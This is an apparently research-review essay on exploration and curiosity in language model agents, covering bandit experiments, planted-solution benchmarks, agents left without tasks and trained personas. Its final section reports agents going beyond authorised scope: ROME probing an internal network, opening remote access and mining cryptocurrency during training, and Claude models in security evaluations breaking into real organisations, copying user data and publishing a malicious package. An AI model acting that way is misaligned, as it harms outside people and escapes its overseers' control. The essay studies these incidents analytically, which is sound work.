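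A player that always picks the button with the highest average payout so far can easily give up on the best button. Suppose it starts by pressing each button once. There is a 40 per cent chance that the best button pays nothing, and an 87 per cent chance that at least one of the others pays. Both happen about 35 per cent of the time. The player then never presses the best button again, because that button's average is zero and the average of any button that has paid once stays above zero.

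The only set-up that worked combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a running tally of presses and average payoffs. It failed without the tally, so GPT-4 could act sensibly on a summary of its experience but didn't reliably produce one. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports similar early commitment in models that were given only a broad goal and had to work out for themselves that they should explore.

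### Labels and traps

Newer models can do much better on bandits, at least when nothing misleads them. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave three models a choice of three options. In the main results each option paid the same amount every time, so one try of each was enough to find the best. The researchers compared the models with UCB1, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to each option's average and shrinks the bonus as it tries the option more often. They then changed only the names of the options. The figures are losses, where 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst:

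| | Random characters as names | "Highest" names the best option | "Highest" names the worst option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Qwen3 and Gemini explored about as well as the algorithm when the options had meaningless names. When the names were meaningful, Qwen3 went straight to "Highest" and tended to stay there. This works well if the name is accurate, but if it is wrong, a payoff of 25 doesn't reveal that another option has a payoff of 75. Gemini mostly avoided this mistake, but its loss rose to 0.56 in a clothing-recommendation version where its general knowledge favored the wrong item. These figures are rough because there were only ten runs per condition.

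The models also explored much more when the options gave rewards of −25, −50 and −75 instead of 75, 50 and 25, although the gaps between the options were the same. Austin and colleagues think the models expect rewards to be positive, and so take a negative one as a sign that they have chosen badly. In both cases, the models explored less when they thought they already had a good answer.

JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, built three search tasks in which this kind of confidence lowers the score. In the first, the model looks for the highest point on a hidden curve with seven low hills and one tall, narrow one. In the second, it explores a tree where some branches start with high rewards that soon level off, while others start low and keep climbing. In the third, it sets 15 true-or-false variables, and most of the score depends on getting four particular ones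 right together.

GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning and given 48 queries, reached 72, 63 and 78 per cent of the maximum score on these searches. Programs of a few lines that mixed random search with refinement reached 97, 96 and 84 per cent. The comparison probably favours the programs, because the same people wrote them and designed the traps.

The researchers then split the 48 queries among four independent runs and kept the best result. GPT-5's score on the tree rose from 63 to 94 per cent, but it hardly changed on the other two searches. A single run could have made the same 48 queries, so splitting them cannot help an agent that already searches as well as possible. It can help an agent that commits too early, because each new run may commit to something better. If a run has a 20 per cent chance of success with 48 queries and a 10 per cent chance with 12, four short runs have a 34 per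 cent chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of at least one success.

### Games without instructions

The most striking improvement has come on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games on a coloured grid. The player gets a few possible actions and must discover the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with the number that people need. When the test came out in March 2026, leading models scored 0.26 per cent, according to ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs it.

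ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines two models that scored below 0.5% on the benchmark. Most often, they saw what an action did but didn't work out how the whole game worked. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had seen by its sixth step that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined them to reproduce the target pattern. The models also mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions following the wrong rules.

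ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9 per cent in September with a harness that carries its hidden reasoning over from one step to the next. Its best score was 62.7 per cent with a harness that keeps only the notes it chooses to write. Other models also improved greatly with a better harness. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that makes a model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and plan with it. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13 to 95 per cent, with no change to its weights.

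So some language model agents can now explore. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. That left few actions for exploring beyond what the game required, although these games are small and may not contain much else to explore.

### A solution in plain sight

An agent may explore well when it knows it lacks something and still ignore something useful that it wasn't looking for. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting complete solutions where agents were likely to come across them.

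The researchers used three existing benchmarks. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line jobs, such as processing data or administering a system. In SWE-Bench Verified, the agent fixes real bugs in published software. For both, the researchers put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, the agent runs errands, such as sending messages and managing a calendar, through simulated apps. For this benchmark, they added a command to the help page, with a note that the command "returns the complete solution to this task".

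The agents ran on gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Command A Reasoning that the researchers had trained on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench. Each agent attempted every task ten times. An agent "found" the solution if the file or command appeared in its output, and "used" it if any later command mentioned it, so opening the file counted as using it.

| | Terminal-Bench: found | used | SWE-Bench: found | used | AppWorld: found | used |
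|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% | 37% | 98% | 17% | 98% | 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79% | 50% | 53% | 6% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Command A Reasoning | 80% | 50% | 94% | 15% | 91% | 6% |

The planted solutions therefore helped less than one would expect. They raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate by 11.4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench (from 44.5 to 55.9 per cent), but by only 1 point on SWE-Bench and 2.6 points on AppWorld.

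A single attempt is a poor guide to what an agent may do over many. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37 per cent of attempts, but it did so at least once in ten attempts on 82.5 per cent of tasks. For Command A Reasoning on AppWorld, the corresponding figures were 6 per cent and about 42 per cent. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, made almost no difference to gpt-oss-120b's rates.

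Even these Terminal-Bench figures come from agents that the researchers had told to investigate every file they found. With less direct prompts, gpt-oss-120b did so less often:

| Added to the basic prompt | Used the planted solution | Success on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23% | 40.0% |
| Explore the environment first | 29% | 41.4% |
| Explore, and be curious | 30% | 42.4% |
| Explore, and reflect on each result | 31% | 42.9% |
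| Explore, and investigate every file found | 37% | 44.5% |

Unprompted use was thus 23 per cent, and asking the model to be curious had almost no effect beyond that of asking it to explore.

More reasoning helped considerably on Terminal-Bench, where gpt-oss-120b used 18 per cent of the solutions it found at low reasoning effort, 37 per cent at medium and 46 per cent at high. On AppWorld, it used almost none at any setting. More reasoning does not always improve exploration either. In JafariRaviz and colleagues' task of finding the tallest hill, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 77 to 58 per cent when they raised its reasoning effort from minimal to medium.

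On SWE-Bench, agents with a command line used the solution less often when they also had a dedicated tool for editing files. The editor cut gpt-oss-120b's use from 16 to 8 per cent in one harness and from 17 to 11 per cent in another. Engländer and colleagues suggest that an agent with an editor falls back on a practised routine of opening and changing files, while one without it has to look around more.

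They also conclude that the settings which maximise curiosity give the best performance on the original tasks, but this is true of their prompts and not of their tools. In the first of those harnesses, adding the editor raised gpt-oss-120b's success on the original SWE-Bench from 6 to 51 per cent, even though it made the agent less likely to open the planted file. When an agent knows an efficient way to do the job, ignoring its surroundings may barely hurt its performance.

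### Weak curiosity or respect for the task

A model might also have a good reason to leave the solution alone. A file named "solution" looks like an answer key, and a user who sets a task may want it done honestly. If developers have trained the model not to cheat on tests, it might avoid the file.

Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 read what the agents wrote in the three turns after finding a solution they didn't use. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. In at most 5 per cent of cases, agents said they preferred their own approach. Far more often, they never mentioned the solution, or mentioned it and moved on. One AppWorld agent, asked to message some friends, listed "solution" among the available apps, then looked up how the phone app worked.

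This is good evidence against deliberate refusal, but it isn't conclusive. Training can teach a model to ignore certain things without giving a reason, and a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its behavior. The judging also had no separate category for an agent that thought using the solution would be cheating.

Two other results make inattention the more likely explanation on Terminal-Bench. When the researchers put the solution in README.md, a file that agents open routinely and that doesn't look like an answer key, gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.5 per cent of attempts, almost exactly as often as solution.sh. If the agent had been deliberately avoiding answer keys, it should have used the README more often. When the researchers interrupted the agent as it found the solution and asked only whether anything it had seen might be relevant, its use of the solution rose to 53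 per cent. The agent could have taken the question as permission, but the question didn't mention the file.

Nobody ran the equivalent of the README test on AppWorld, where agents almost never used the solution. A preference for doing the task properly could explain more of the behaviour there.

On Terminal-Bench, these agents often left an unexplained file unopened. A strong drive to explore would have led them to open it because it was unfamiliar, and skilful exploration for the sake of the task would have led them to open it because it might help. The experiment is therefore evidence against both in these models. The "environmental curiosity" that Engländer and colleagues describe is mostly a matter of noticing, and has little to do with the five conditions that Amayuelas and colleagues set for curiosity.

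Developers may want agents to notice more, but an agent that attends to everything in its working directory will also notice a forgotten file of passwords. It is hard to infer from these results how much current agents notice, because the models tested were open-weight ones from 2025, well behind the best of late 2026. Given the jump on ARC-AGI-3, a weakness in exploration may not last even a few months.

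### How training on tasks changes exploration

Engländer and colleagues suspected that the agents had learned to look only for what they expected. To test this, they trained one copy of Command A Reasoning on its own successful attempts at AppWorld tasks, and another on its successful attempts at a broader range of command-line tasks. On the first try, the AppWorld-trained model solved 44 per cent of AppWorld tasks, against 35 per cent for the broadly trained model. Given ten tries, however, the broadly trained model solved slightly more. It also used the planted solution at least once on 42 per cent of tasks, against 27 per cent for the AppWorld-trained model.

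The researchers didn't report how the model behaved before task training, so their results don't show that this training made the models less curious. Training on one kind of task also doesn't always reduce exploration on that kind of task. On SWE-Bench, a model trained on similar bug fixes used the planted solution in 21 per cent of attempts, compared with 15 per cent for the model trained on command-line tasks.

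Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, do compare models before and after training. They measured exploration directly by listing things that a competent explorer should discover in each environment, such as a location, an important object or an action that works on it. An agent's *exploration checkpoint coverage* is the share of this list that it reaches:

coverage = checkpoints reached / checkpoints in the environment

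In one study, researchers placed agents in text versions of a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game, and told them to explore freely for up to 100 steps. Each agent then passed its notes to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, which tried to carry out tasks in the same environment.

| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in the other agent's success, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
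| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Training on task reward alone cut coverage by about 10 points in both small models, partly because they stopped exploring sooner. In the laboratory, Qwen2.5-7B explored for an average of 63 steps before training and 7 afterwards. It may have learned to finish quickly more than it lost the ability to explore. Poor exploration was also slightly worse than none, because incomplete notes lowered the other agent's success.

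Ye and colleagues then used coverage as a reward. Their training method samples several runs from the same starting point and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If four runs cover 20, 30, 30 and 40 per cent of the checkpoints, the last becomes more likely and the first less likely. They rewarded one run in six for coverage and the rest for completing tasks. Qwen3-4B's success rate rose to 77.2 per cent, compared with 73.9 per cent after training on tasks alone. It rose further, to 79.5 per cent, when the model could explore before starting a task.

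Training Qwen3-4B only to explore, with no task reward, raised its success rate from 23.4 to 48.7 per cent. Exploration training also changed how agents behaved when nobody had asked them to explore. In failed attempts at tasks, agents with only task training repeated actions 63 per cent of the time and never recovered from an error. Agents with both kinds of training repeated actions 25 per cent of the time and recovered from errors 20 per cent of the time. They also used 7.5 per cent of their actions to seek information, up from 1 per cent with task training alone.

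This habit of exploring carries over from one setting to another, but the reward that produced it isn't really intrinsic. Designers write the checkpoints in advance, so the agent gets no reward for discovering something they didn't list. Looking for information after an error also serves the task, so it isn't evidence of a drive to explore.

### Rewards that make exploration pay

Training can also encourage exploration without rewarding it directly. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, an agent makes several attempts at the same problem and training rewards their combined result. Suppose the agent's usual method works 40 per cent of the time, but it could instead use one attempt to inspect the environment, failing that attempt but guaranteeing success on every later one. The usual method is better if training rewards each attempt separately. Over three attempts, however, inspecting first is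 better because it produces 2 successes, while the usual method produces 1.2 on average.

Jiang and colleagues brought this approach to language model agents in 2025. The exploration that agents learn this way is instrumental, because exploring on the first attempt helps only by improving later ones. An agent that had learned this perfectly would stop exploring on its last attempt, whereas one with an exploration drive might continue. Varying the number of attempts left could therefore help distinguish the two.

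Other methods reward unusual output. Curiosity-Driven Exploration, which Dai and colleagues developed, measures how improbable a response is by its *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | earlier text) )

Here T is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model writes one at a time, and yₜ is the token at position t. The perplexity is 2 if the model gave each token in its answer a probability of one half, and 10 if it gave each a probability of one tenth. The bonus keeps the model from settling too early on one way of answering. It has to stay small compared with the reward for a correct answer, or the model could get more reward by writing nonsense.

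A bonus for unusual output can fail to reward informative actions. An agent gets the bonus for a command that the model rarely writes, even if the model can predict exactly what the command will do, but gets almost none for a routine command on an unfamiliar server, where the result may be very informative. On a real computer, an agent that tends to act unusually may also be riskier than one that tends to seek information.

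*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a bonus for final answers the model has rarely reached, regardless of how it words its reasoning. A maths problem has far fewer plausible answers than ways to reason about it, so there is less to explore. But the paper proves that in the worst case the model still has to try the lines of reasoning one by one, unless learning from one also improves others that lead to the same answer.

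### Whether task training suppresses or creates exploration

Training on tasks can increase or reduce exploration, depending on what the tasks require. When a familiar routine is enough to solve them, exploring further uses up steps without adding reward, so training tends to remove it. Ye and colleagues' small models became better at their tasks and explored less. The routine can then fail when conditions change. When the researchers moved objects, changed what actions required and added distractions in the household environment, the agent with only task training succeeded much less often, while the agent with exploration training held up better.

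Training on tasks that hide something the agent needs should tend to strengthen exploration. GPT-6 Astra's results are consistent with this, though OpenAI's training methods are not public and the harness accounts for part of the score. The evidence that training suppresses exploration comes mostly from small models trained on a few environments, and it would be a mistake to extend it to leading models that have trained on a far wider range of tasks.

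Neither effect requires an exploration drive. Task reward most plausibly produces a habit of exploring in situations that resemble those where exploring helped. Such a habit could lead the agent to waste steps where there is nothing useful to find, particularly if training never penalized wasted steps.

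## What language model agents do when they are given no task

An agent with a task may explore because exploring helps with the task, so it is hard to tell whether the agent has a drive to explore. Some researchers have therefore given agents no task and recorded what the agents did.

### Eighteen runs

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) ran six models with no task, three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself, and the harness immediately restarted it with that note and its full history. The agent could store and search memories, and it could message a human operator, who answered but usually didn't start conversations. It had no files to inspect and couldn't run code.

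Szeider sorted the runs into three groups. In seven, the agent set itself a project and worked on it. In four, it ran experiments on its own workings, and in the other seven it philosophised about its own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself | Messages to the operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
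| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

One o3 agent decided to "build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration" and began with ant colonies. Some search algorithms imitate ants by marking good routes with a simulated pheromone. The agent proposed a negative pheromone for bad routes, wrote out the algorithm, analysed it on a toy network with two edges and drafted a simulation. It couldn't run the code, so in the last cycle it traced the program in text and listed four bugs.

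A Gemini agent spent its first cycles asking the operator about its purpose and building a description of itself. It then tested whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that it would open the ninth cycle by messaging the operator, but it reread its self-description first. The agent called this a "fascinating result" and switched to predicting only the type of action. It then predicted that it would start with its memory tools, as it had just done.

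An Opus agent began by observing that it was both the experiment and the experimenter. It moved from the Ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, to Gödel's theorems, theories of consciousness and chaos theory. It ended with the thought that a conversation may mean more because it is finite.

The pattern clearly depended on the model. Shuffling the 18 labels at random would give any one model three matching labels about 9 per cent of the time, but three of the six models had them. Szeider describes some models as adopting a pattern "deterministically", but three runs can't establish that, because a model that chose projects only half the time would still choose them in all three runs one time in eight.

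The groups also overlap. For example, Grok's project was to engineer emotions as memory functions, and one of Sonnet's experiments used creative work to test whether its skills transferred. Szeider doesn't report that independent raters sorted the runs.

### How spontaneous it was

Szeider calls these patterns spontaneous and still held in a later lecture, *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (2026), that "whatever emerges comes from the model". The topics were unprompted in the sense that nobody told the agents to write about ants or the Ship of Theseus, but the system prompt did tell them to explore. It described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to "proactively choose what to explore". The o3 agent's statement of its aim repeats two words of that prompt.

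The harness also passed each cycle's output to the next through a template for reflection and planning. Szeider found loops of reflection and planning in every agent and suggests they may be a fundamental pattern, but the template prompted the agents to do both.

The operator influenced some runs too. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the aim was to observe "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate. The agent then chose emergence as its first topic. The Opus agent turned from Gödel to scientific theories after the operator questioned a connection it had drawn, and its closing thoughts about finitude followed the operator's remark about being mortal. The three models that sent the most messages were the ones that never took up a project. Their conversations may have drawn them towards philosophy, or philosophising may have led them to send more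 messages.

The agents had only a memory store and an operator to work with, so they had little to investigate except what they already knew and their own situation. This makes it less surprising that 11 of the 18 runs were about the agent itself. It also makes Szeider's observation that no agent tried to persist beyond its session less reassuring, because the tools gave the agents no way to do so. It is more reassuring that no agent asked for more capabilities, because any of them could have asked the operator.

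Szeider set the sampling temperature between 0 and 0.2, so the models nearly always produced their most probable words. Three runs of one model were therefore closer to repeats of a single run than to independent samples. But low temperature can't explain all of the consistency, because Grok ran at 0 and still fell into a different group each time.

### The same freedom with files to read

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) comes closer to a proper control. It tested ten models in four simulated public-service workplaces, such as a hospital planning its ward cover and a city dividing up a budget. Each workplace was a folder of records containing problems that an agent could find and fix, and nothing in it changed unless the agent changed it. Three of the prompts were open: "Do what you want", "Explore the environment and decide what to do" and "You have no assigned task". A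 fourth assigned the task of writing a short summary of the files. Each model did 15 runs for every combination of prompt and workplace, at a temperature of 0.7. A run could last up to 50 turns, but the agent could stop at any time.

| | Open prompts | Set task |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent read the records | 96.9% | 50.0% |
| Runs in which it produced something or set itself a task | 18.7% | 86.0% |

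Agents read more when they had no task, as the first row shows, but much of this was rereading, which makes it weaker evidence of curiosity. Across all the runs, agents spent 27.3 per cent of their turns rereading files and only 7.9 per cent reading records for the first time. Rereading an unchanged file provides no new information unless the agent no longer has the text in its context. An agent seeking information gain should therefore have stopped or tried something else, but in about 80 per cent of the open runs, the agent wrote no file and continued until it reached the limit.

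In 32.4 per cent of the open runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, although it had no way to ask for one. With the same prompts but a nearly empty folder, this happened in only 1.2 per cent of runs. The agents may have been reading the records to work out what somebody wanted from them. Kozachek and Srivastava also told agents to look at the files and "see what needs doing", and nine of the models behaved almost exactly as they had under the open prompts, which supports this interpretation.

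The researchers then reworded two of the open prompts without changing their meaning and tested two small models on them. Each model still produced the same general type of outcome, but the rates varied widely. In the education workplace, Qwen2.5-7B responded that it needed an instruction in 60 per cent of runs under the original "Do what you want". That rate fell to zero under one rewording and rose to 100 per cent under another. A single prompt, such as Szeider's, is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often a model does something when left alone. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) reports that the tasks an agent set itself also depended heavily on the prompt, and that the agent didn't explore its own files unless the system prompt encouraged it.

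Claude Sonnet 4 was tested in both experiments. In Szeider's, it studied itself or philosophised in all three runs. In the other, where it was given a folder of records, it typically read each file once, wrote one summary and stopped. The prompts and temperatures also differed, so the files may not be the only cause. Still, the contrast makes it hard to conclude that the model examines itself by default.

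A larger set of tools had a similar effect in a third experiment. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, told 20 models to write about anything they wanted. A judge model labelled 84 per cent of the 400 essays "contemplative", and the most common subjects were memory and attention. The researchers then told the same models that they had "some free time", and gave them a terminal and web access for up to ten turns. This time the models differed more in what they chose to do. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured mathematical pictures, such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models made more tool calls and covered more subjects in a session. This may show a stronger preference for variety, but weaker models also got confused by the tools and quit early.

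Model output looks even less like the result of a choice when there is almost no prompt. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave models minimal inputs with no topic. GPT-OSS mostly wrote about programming (27.1 per cent) and mathematics (24.6 per cent), DeepSeek often produced religious text, and Qwen often produced multiple-choice questions. A simpler explanation than a drive towards these subjects is that each model produces the kinds of text its training made likely.

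### A better control

Kozachek and Srivastava's main results pool the three open prompts, so they don't isolate the effect of the word "explore". Most of the models they tested are also small or old. A better test of Szeider's claim would use the same harness and tools throughout and change only the description of the agent. One group of agents might read that it was designed for exploration, another that it was designed for careful upkeep, and a third would get no description. If only the first group explored, the prompt would be the most likely cause of the exploration.

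The experimenter should also vary how much new information the agents can find. Half the agents could start in an unfamiliar folder, and half in one whose full contents were already in their context. An agent drawn to information would spend longer in the unfamiliar folder, while one that was filling time would behave much the same in either. The operator would send scripted replies or none, and raters would classify the runs without knowing which model or prompt had produced them. The experimenter would learn far more about a model from thirty runs at an ordinary temperature than from three at a temperature near zero.

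Even this design would not show what an agent would give up for information. To measure that, the experimenter could add a small task with a fixed number of turns and keep the unfamiliar folder unrelated to it, so that each look inside used up a turn the agent needed for the task.

### Free-choice weeks in the AI Village

The AI Village is a much richer setting, but it has no experimental controls. AI Digest runs it and gives each agent its own computer, internet access and a memory that lasts from week to week. All the agents share a group chat. AI Digest normally assigns a goal, but in August, October and December 2025 and February 2026 it let the agents choose.

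Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote AI Digest's summaries of these weeks, which carry a warning that they may contain mistakes. The August summary, *Pursue whatever you'd like to*, reports that Claude Opus 4 made its first 512 tile in the number game 2048 and later its first 128 tile. That order is impossible because a player builds a 512 by merging smaller tiles, including 128s. The organisers' opening messages and the quotations from agents are more reliable evidence.

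The messages that opened the free weeks also guided the agents' choices. According to AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025), the organiser told the agents in October that they could choose any goal that didn't involve documents, spreadsheets or reports of supposed bugs. The message explained that they had lately been doing a lot of this, and that the bugs were mostly their own mistakes. It also suggested that they shouldn't all pick the same goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then made animated art in code, and described in its posts how it debugged a piece called "Flowing Noise Waves".

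In AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), the December message asked agents to pick "something entirely new" and suggested clearing their inboxes as a side project. Gemini agents still went back to cataloguing supposed faults, until the organiser told them that most of these were wrong inputs. One agent then wrote that its "Atlas of Friction" was based on misinterpretations and that continuing it would be a waste of time.

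In February, the organiser again encouraged agents to do something new and different, and urged them "not to sleep, wait, or monitor" (AI Digest, *Pick your own goal*, 2026). The same message announced that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the longest-serving agent, would retire that week. One agent chose to build a "Time Capsule" of how the agents had worked together. It may have got the idea from the announcement, though its months of stored history gave it plenty of material for such a project anyway.

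The variety of projects is weak evidence that the agents sought novelty, because in three of the four weeks the organisers had asked for something new or ruled out the usual work. They did this because some agents otherwise kept going back to the same spreadsheets and bug reports. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, a review by the AI Village organisers, describes a small experiment that also suggests the agents seldom sought novelty unprompted. In a competition to win as many computer games as possible, agents copied each other's choice of game. When the organisers reran it without shared information, each agent stayed with the first game it landed on.

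The review calls the Village "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment". Each model has only one copy there, with one accumulated memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, recorded interface errors in its memory during an earlier goal and may therefore have expected more of them. Its interest in faults could come from the model itself or only from that copy's notes. Agents also influence each other, and each of these weeks had only 15 to 20 hours of activity.

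### Curiosity as a trained trait

When models given the same prompt behave differently, the most likely explanation is the character that developers train into them. After a language model has learned to predict text, further training teaches it to answer as a particular assistant. Anthropic has said since 2024 that it trains Claude towards traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. In the method it described, the model writes messages relevant to a trait, drafts several answers to each, and ranks the answers by how well they fit the intended character. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like those it ranked highly.

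This training rewards answers that sound like those of a curious character. It doesn't measure whether the model has learned anything, so it differs from the intrinsic rewards given to game-playing agents. It could still change what an agent does. If told it was free to explore, a model that has learned to continue text as a curious character would probably write what such a character would do. That may mean asking questions and relating ideas to each other in a conversation, or opening files when the model is acting as an agent.

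Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report published with the model in April 2026, includes tests of which tasks the model prefers. According to *Task Preferences*, a set of notes on the card, Anthropic compared 3,600 invented tasks in pairs. Mythos Preview was the first model whose choices had a statistically significant positive correlation with agency, meaning roughly how much complexity and independent exploration a task involves. Across all the models, a task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty predicted preferences better than its agency did. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic's researchers think the model liked philosophy and invented languages for their novelty, open-endedness and sophistication, not out of any special attachment to the subjects.

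This is the best evidence so far of a general taste for novelty in a language model. But the test measured only which tasks a model prefers, so it does not show whether the model would neglect a task to explore. Difficulty may also explain part of the result. Tasks that need more independence tend to be harder, and Mythos Preview's preferences correlated with difficulty more strongly than those of any other model tested.

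The same model did not seek much novelty in conversation with itself. *Section 7*, another part of the notes, reports that when Anthropic let two copies talk freely, 55 per cent of the conversations ended in circular discussion of their inability to conclude, though either copy could have changed the subject. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic's Kyle Fish recalled similar convergence in earlier Claude models, with every one of a batch of open-ended conversations seeming to follow much the same pattern.

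Models' statements about their own curiosity add little evidence. According to *Eleos AI Research*, Mythos Preview wrote "I notice something that seems like curiosity" in interviews with an outside group. The card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, describes the model as unusually sceptical of its self-reports, and Anthropic says it repeatedly asked the researchers to check them against its internal states. This scepticism seems justified. In a follow-up that Szeider described in the 2026 lecture, agents tried to submit data to a form that rejected every attempt, and rated how unpleasant this was from 1 to 7. A tool that did nothing, but was described as restoring their "equilibrium", lowered the ratings by an average of 1.17 points. If a sentence in the context can change the ratings that much, a system prompt about exploration could well lead a model to report fascination.

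### Drive, persona or completion

An agent may explore because its prompt mentions exploration, in which case it is completing the prompt. This explains much of Szeider's results and is consistent with Kozachek and Srivastava's experiment, where rewording the prompt changed behaviour. It can't explain everything, because GPT-5 and Opus received the same prompt and behaved quite differently from each other in every run.

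A persona, the character that a model has learned to present, explains those differences better. That persona need not be curious. Szeider attributes the projects of GPT-5 and o3 to training that favours finished work, which is plausible, though nobody outside OpenAI can check it. The direct test would compare each model with its *base model*, the version that has learned only to predict text. None of these experiments made that comparison, and Wang, Lobanova and colleagues list its absence as a limitation of their work.

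The agents showed little sign of an exploration drive. They reread the same files, and the Village's organisers needed to ask for something new. However, this evidence comes mostly from older models, and Mythos Preview's preferences suggest that newer ones may differ.

A persona and a drive can also be the same thing. If character training made an agent explore in many settings, even when exploring used up turns it needed for its task, the agent would have an exploration drive in the sense used here.

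## Incidents in which agents went beyond their authorised scope

In the best-documented cases of unauthorised exploration, every agent had a task, and most could not finish it. It is therefore hard to tell from these cases whether an agent would explore for its own sake, but they do show what else can lead an agent beyond its authorised scope.

### ROME

ROME is an open-source agent model that a team affiliated with Alibaba built mainly for programming and command-line work. According to the team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), they found out that ROME was misbehaving during training when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

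The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its own records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused the traffic. In the most striking case, it opened a channel for remote access from outside the company's network. It also diverted processors meant for training to cryptocurrency mining.

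According to *Let It Flow*, the prompts hadn't asked for these behaviours and the tasks didn't require them. The paper calls them "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The phrase is confusing, because a side effect isn't a means to an end, as an instrumental action is. If the agent probed the network for a file that its task needed, that was instrumental exploration, or persistence if something had blocked the usual way of getting the file. Mining is harder to explain. It has no obvious use in a programming task, and it teaches an agent very little about its surroundings, so an exploration drive doesn't explain it either.

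Training may have reinforced actions that happened to occur in successful episodes without contributing to the success. Checking this would require knowing whether episodes with mining earned more reward than others. The paper's account of the incident doesn't include this comparison, describe the tasks, quote the agent's reasoning or count the episodes affected. It is good evidence of what the agent did but little evidence of why. The mining could even have been random variation, since a rare sequence of actions can recur by chance over a very large number of episodes.

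Without needing to know the motive, the team built a system that plants temptations in ordinary tasks, such as a coding job that nudges the agent to change protected system files as a shortcut. The team then produced examples of agents completing these tasks safely and used them in later training. This should help agents resist similar temptations, but it is less clear whether it would prevent mining, which nobody had foreseen.

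### Seven runs by Claude models

In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. It described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August and published a much longer assessment in September. The four incidents span seven runs, because models attacked the same company in four runs of one test.

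Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The prompts also didn't say which systems were part of the exercise. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of work, and in each the model had run into an obstacle:

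| Model | Obstacle | What the model did outside the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | Took control of an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag, in one run after about 1,800 actions | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, and copied user data |
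| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan required an account that it didn't have | Published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software, which 15 outside systems installed |
| Internal research model | The test had shut down its target after 24 hours | Broke into the system of an unrelated organisation |

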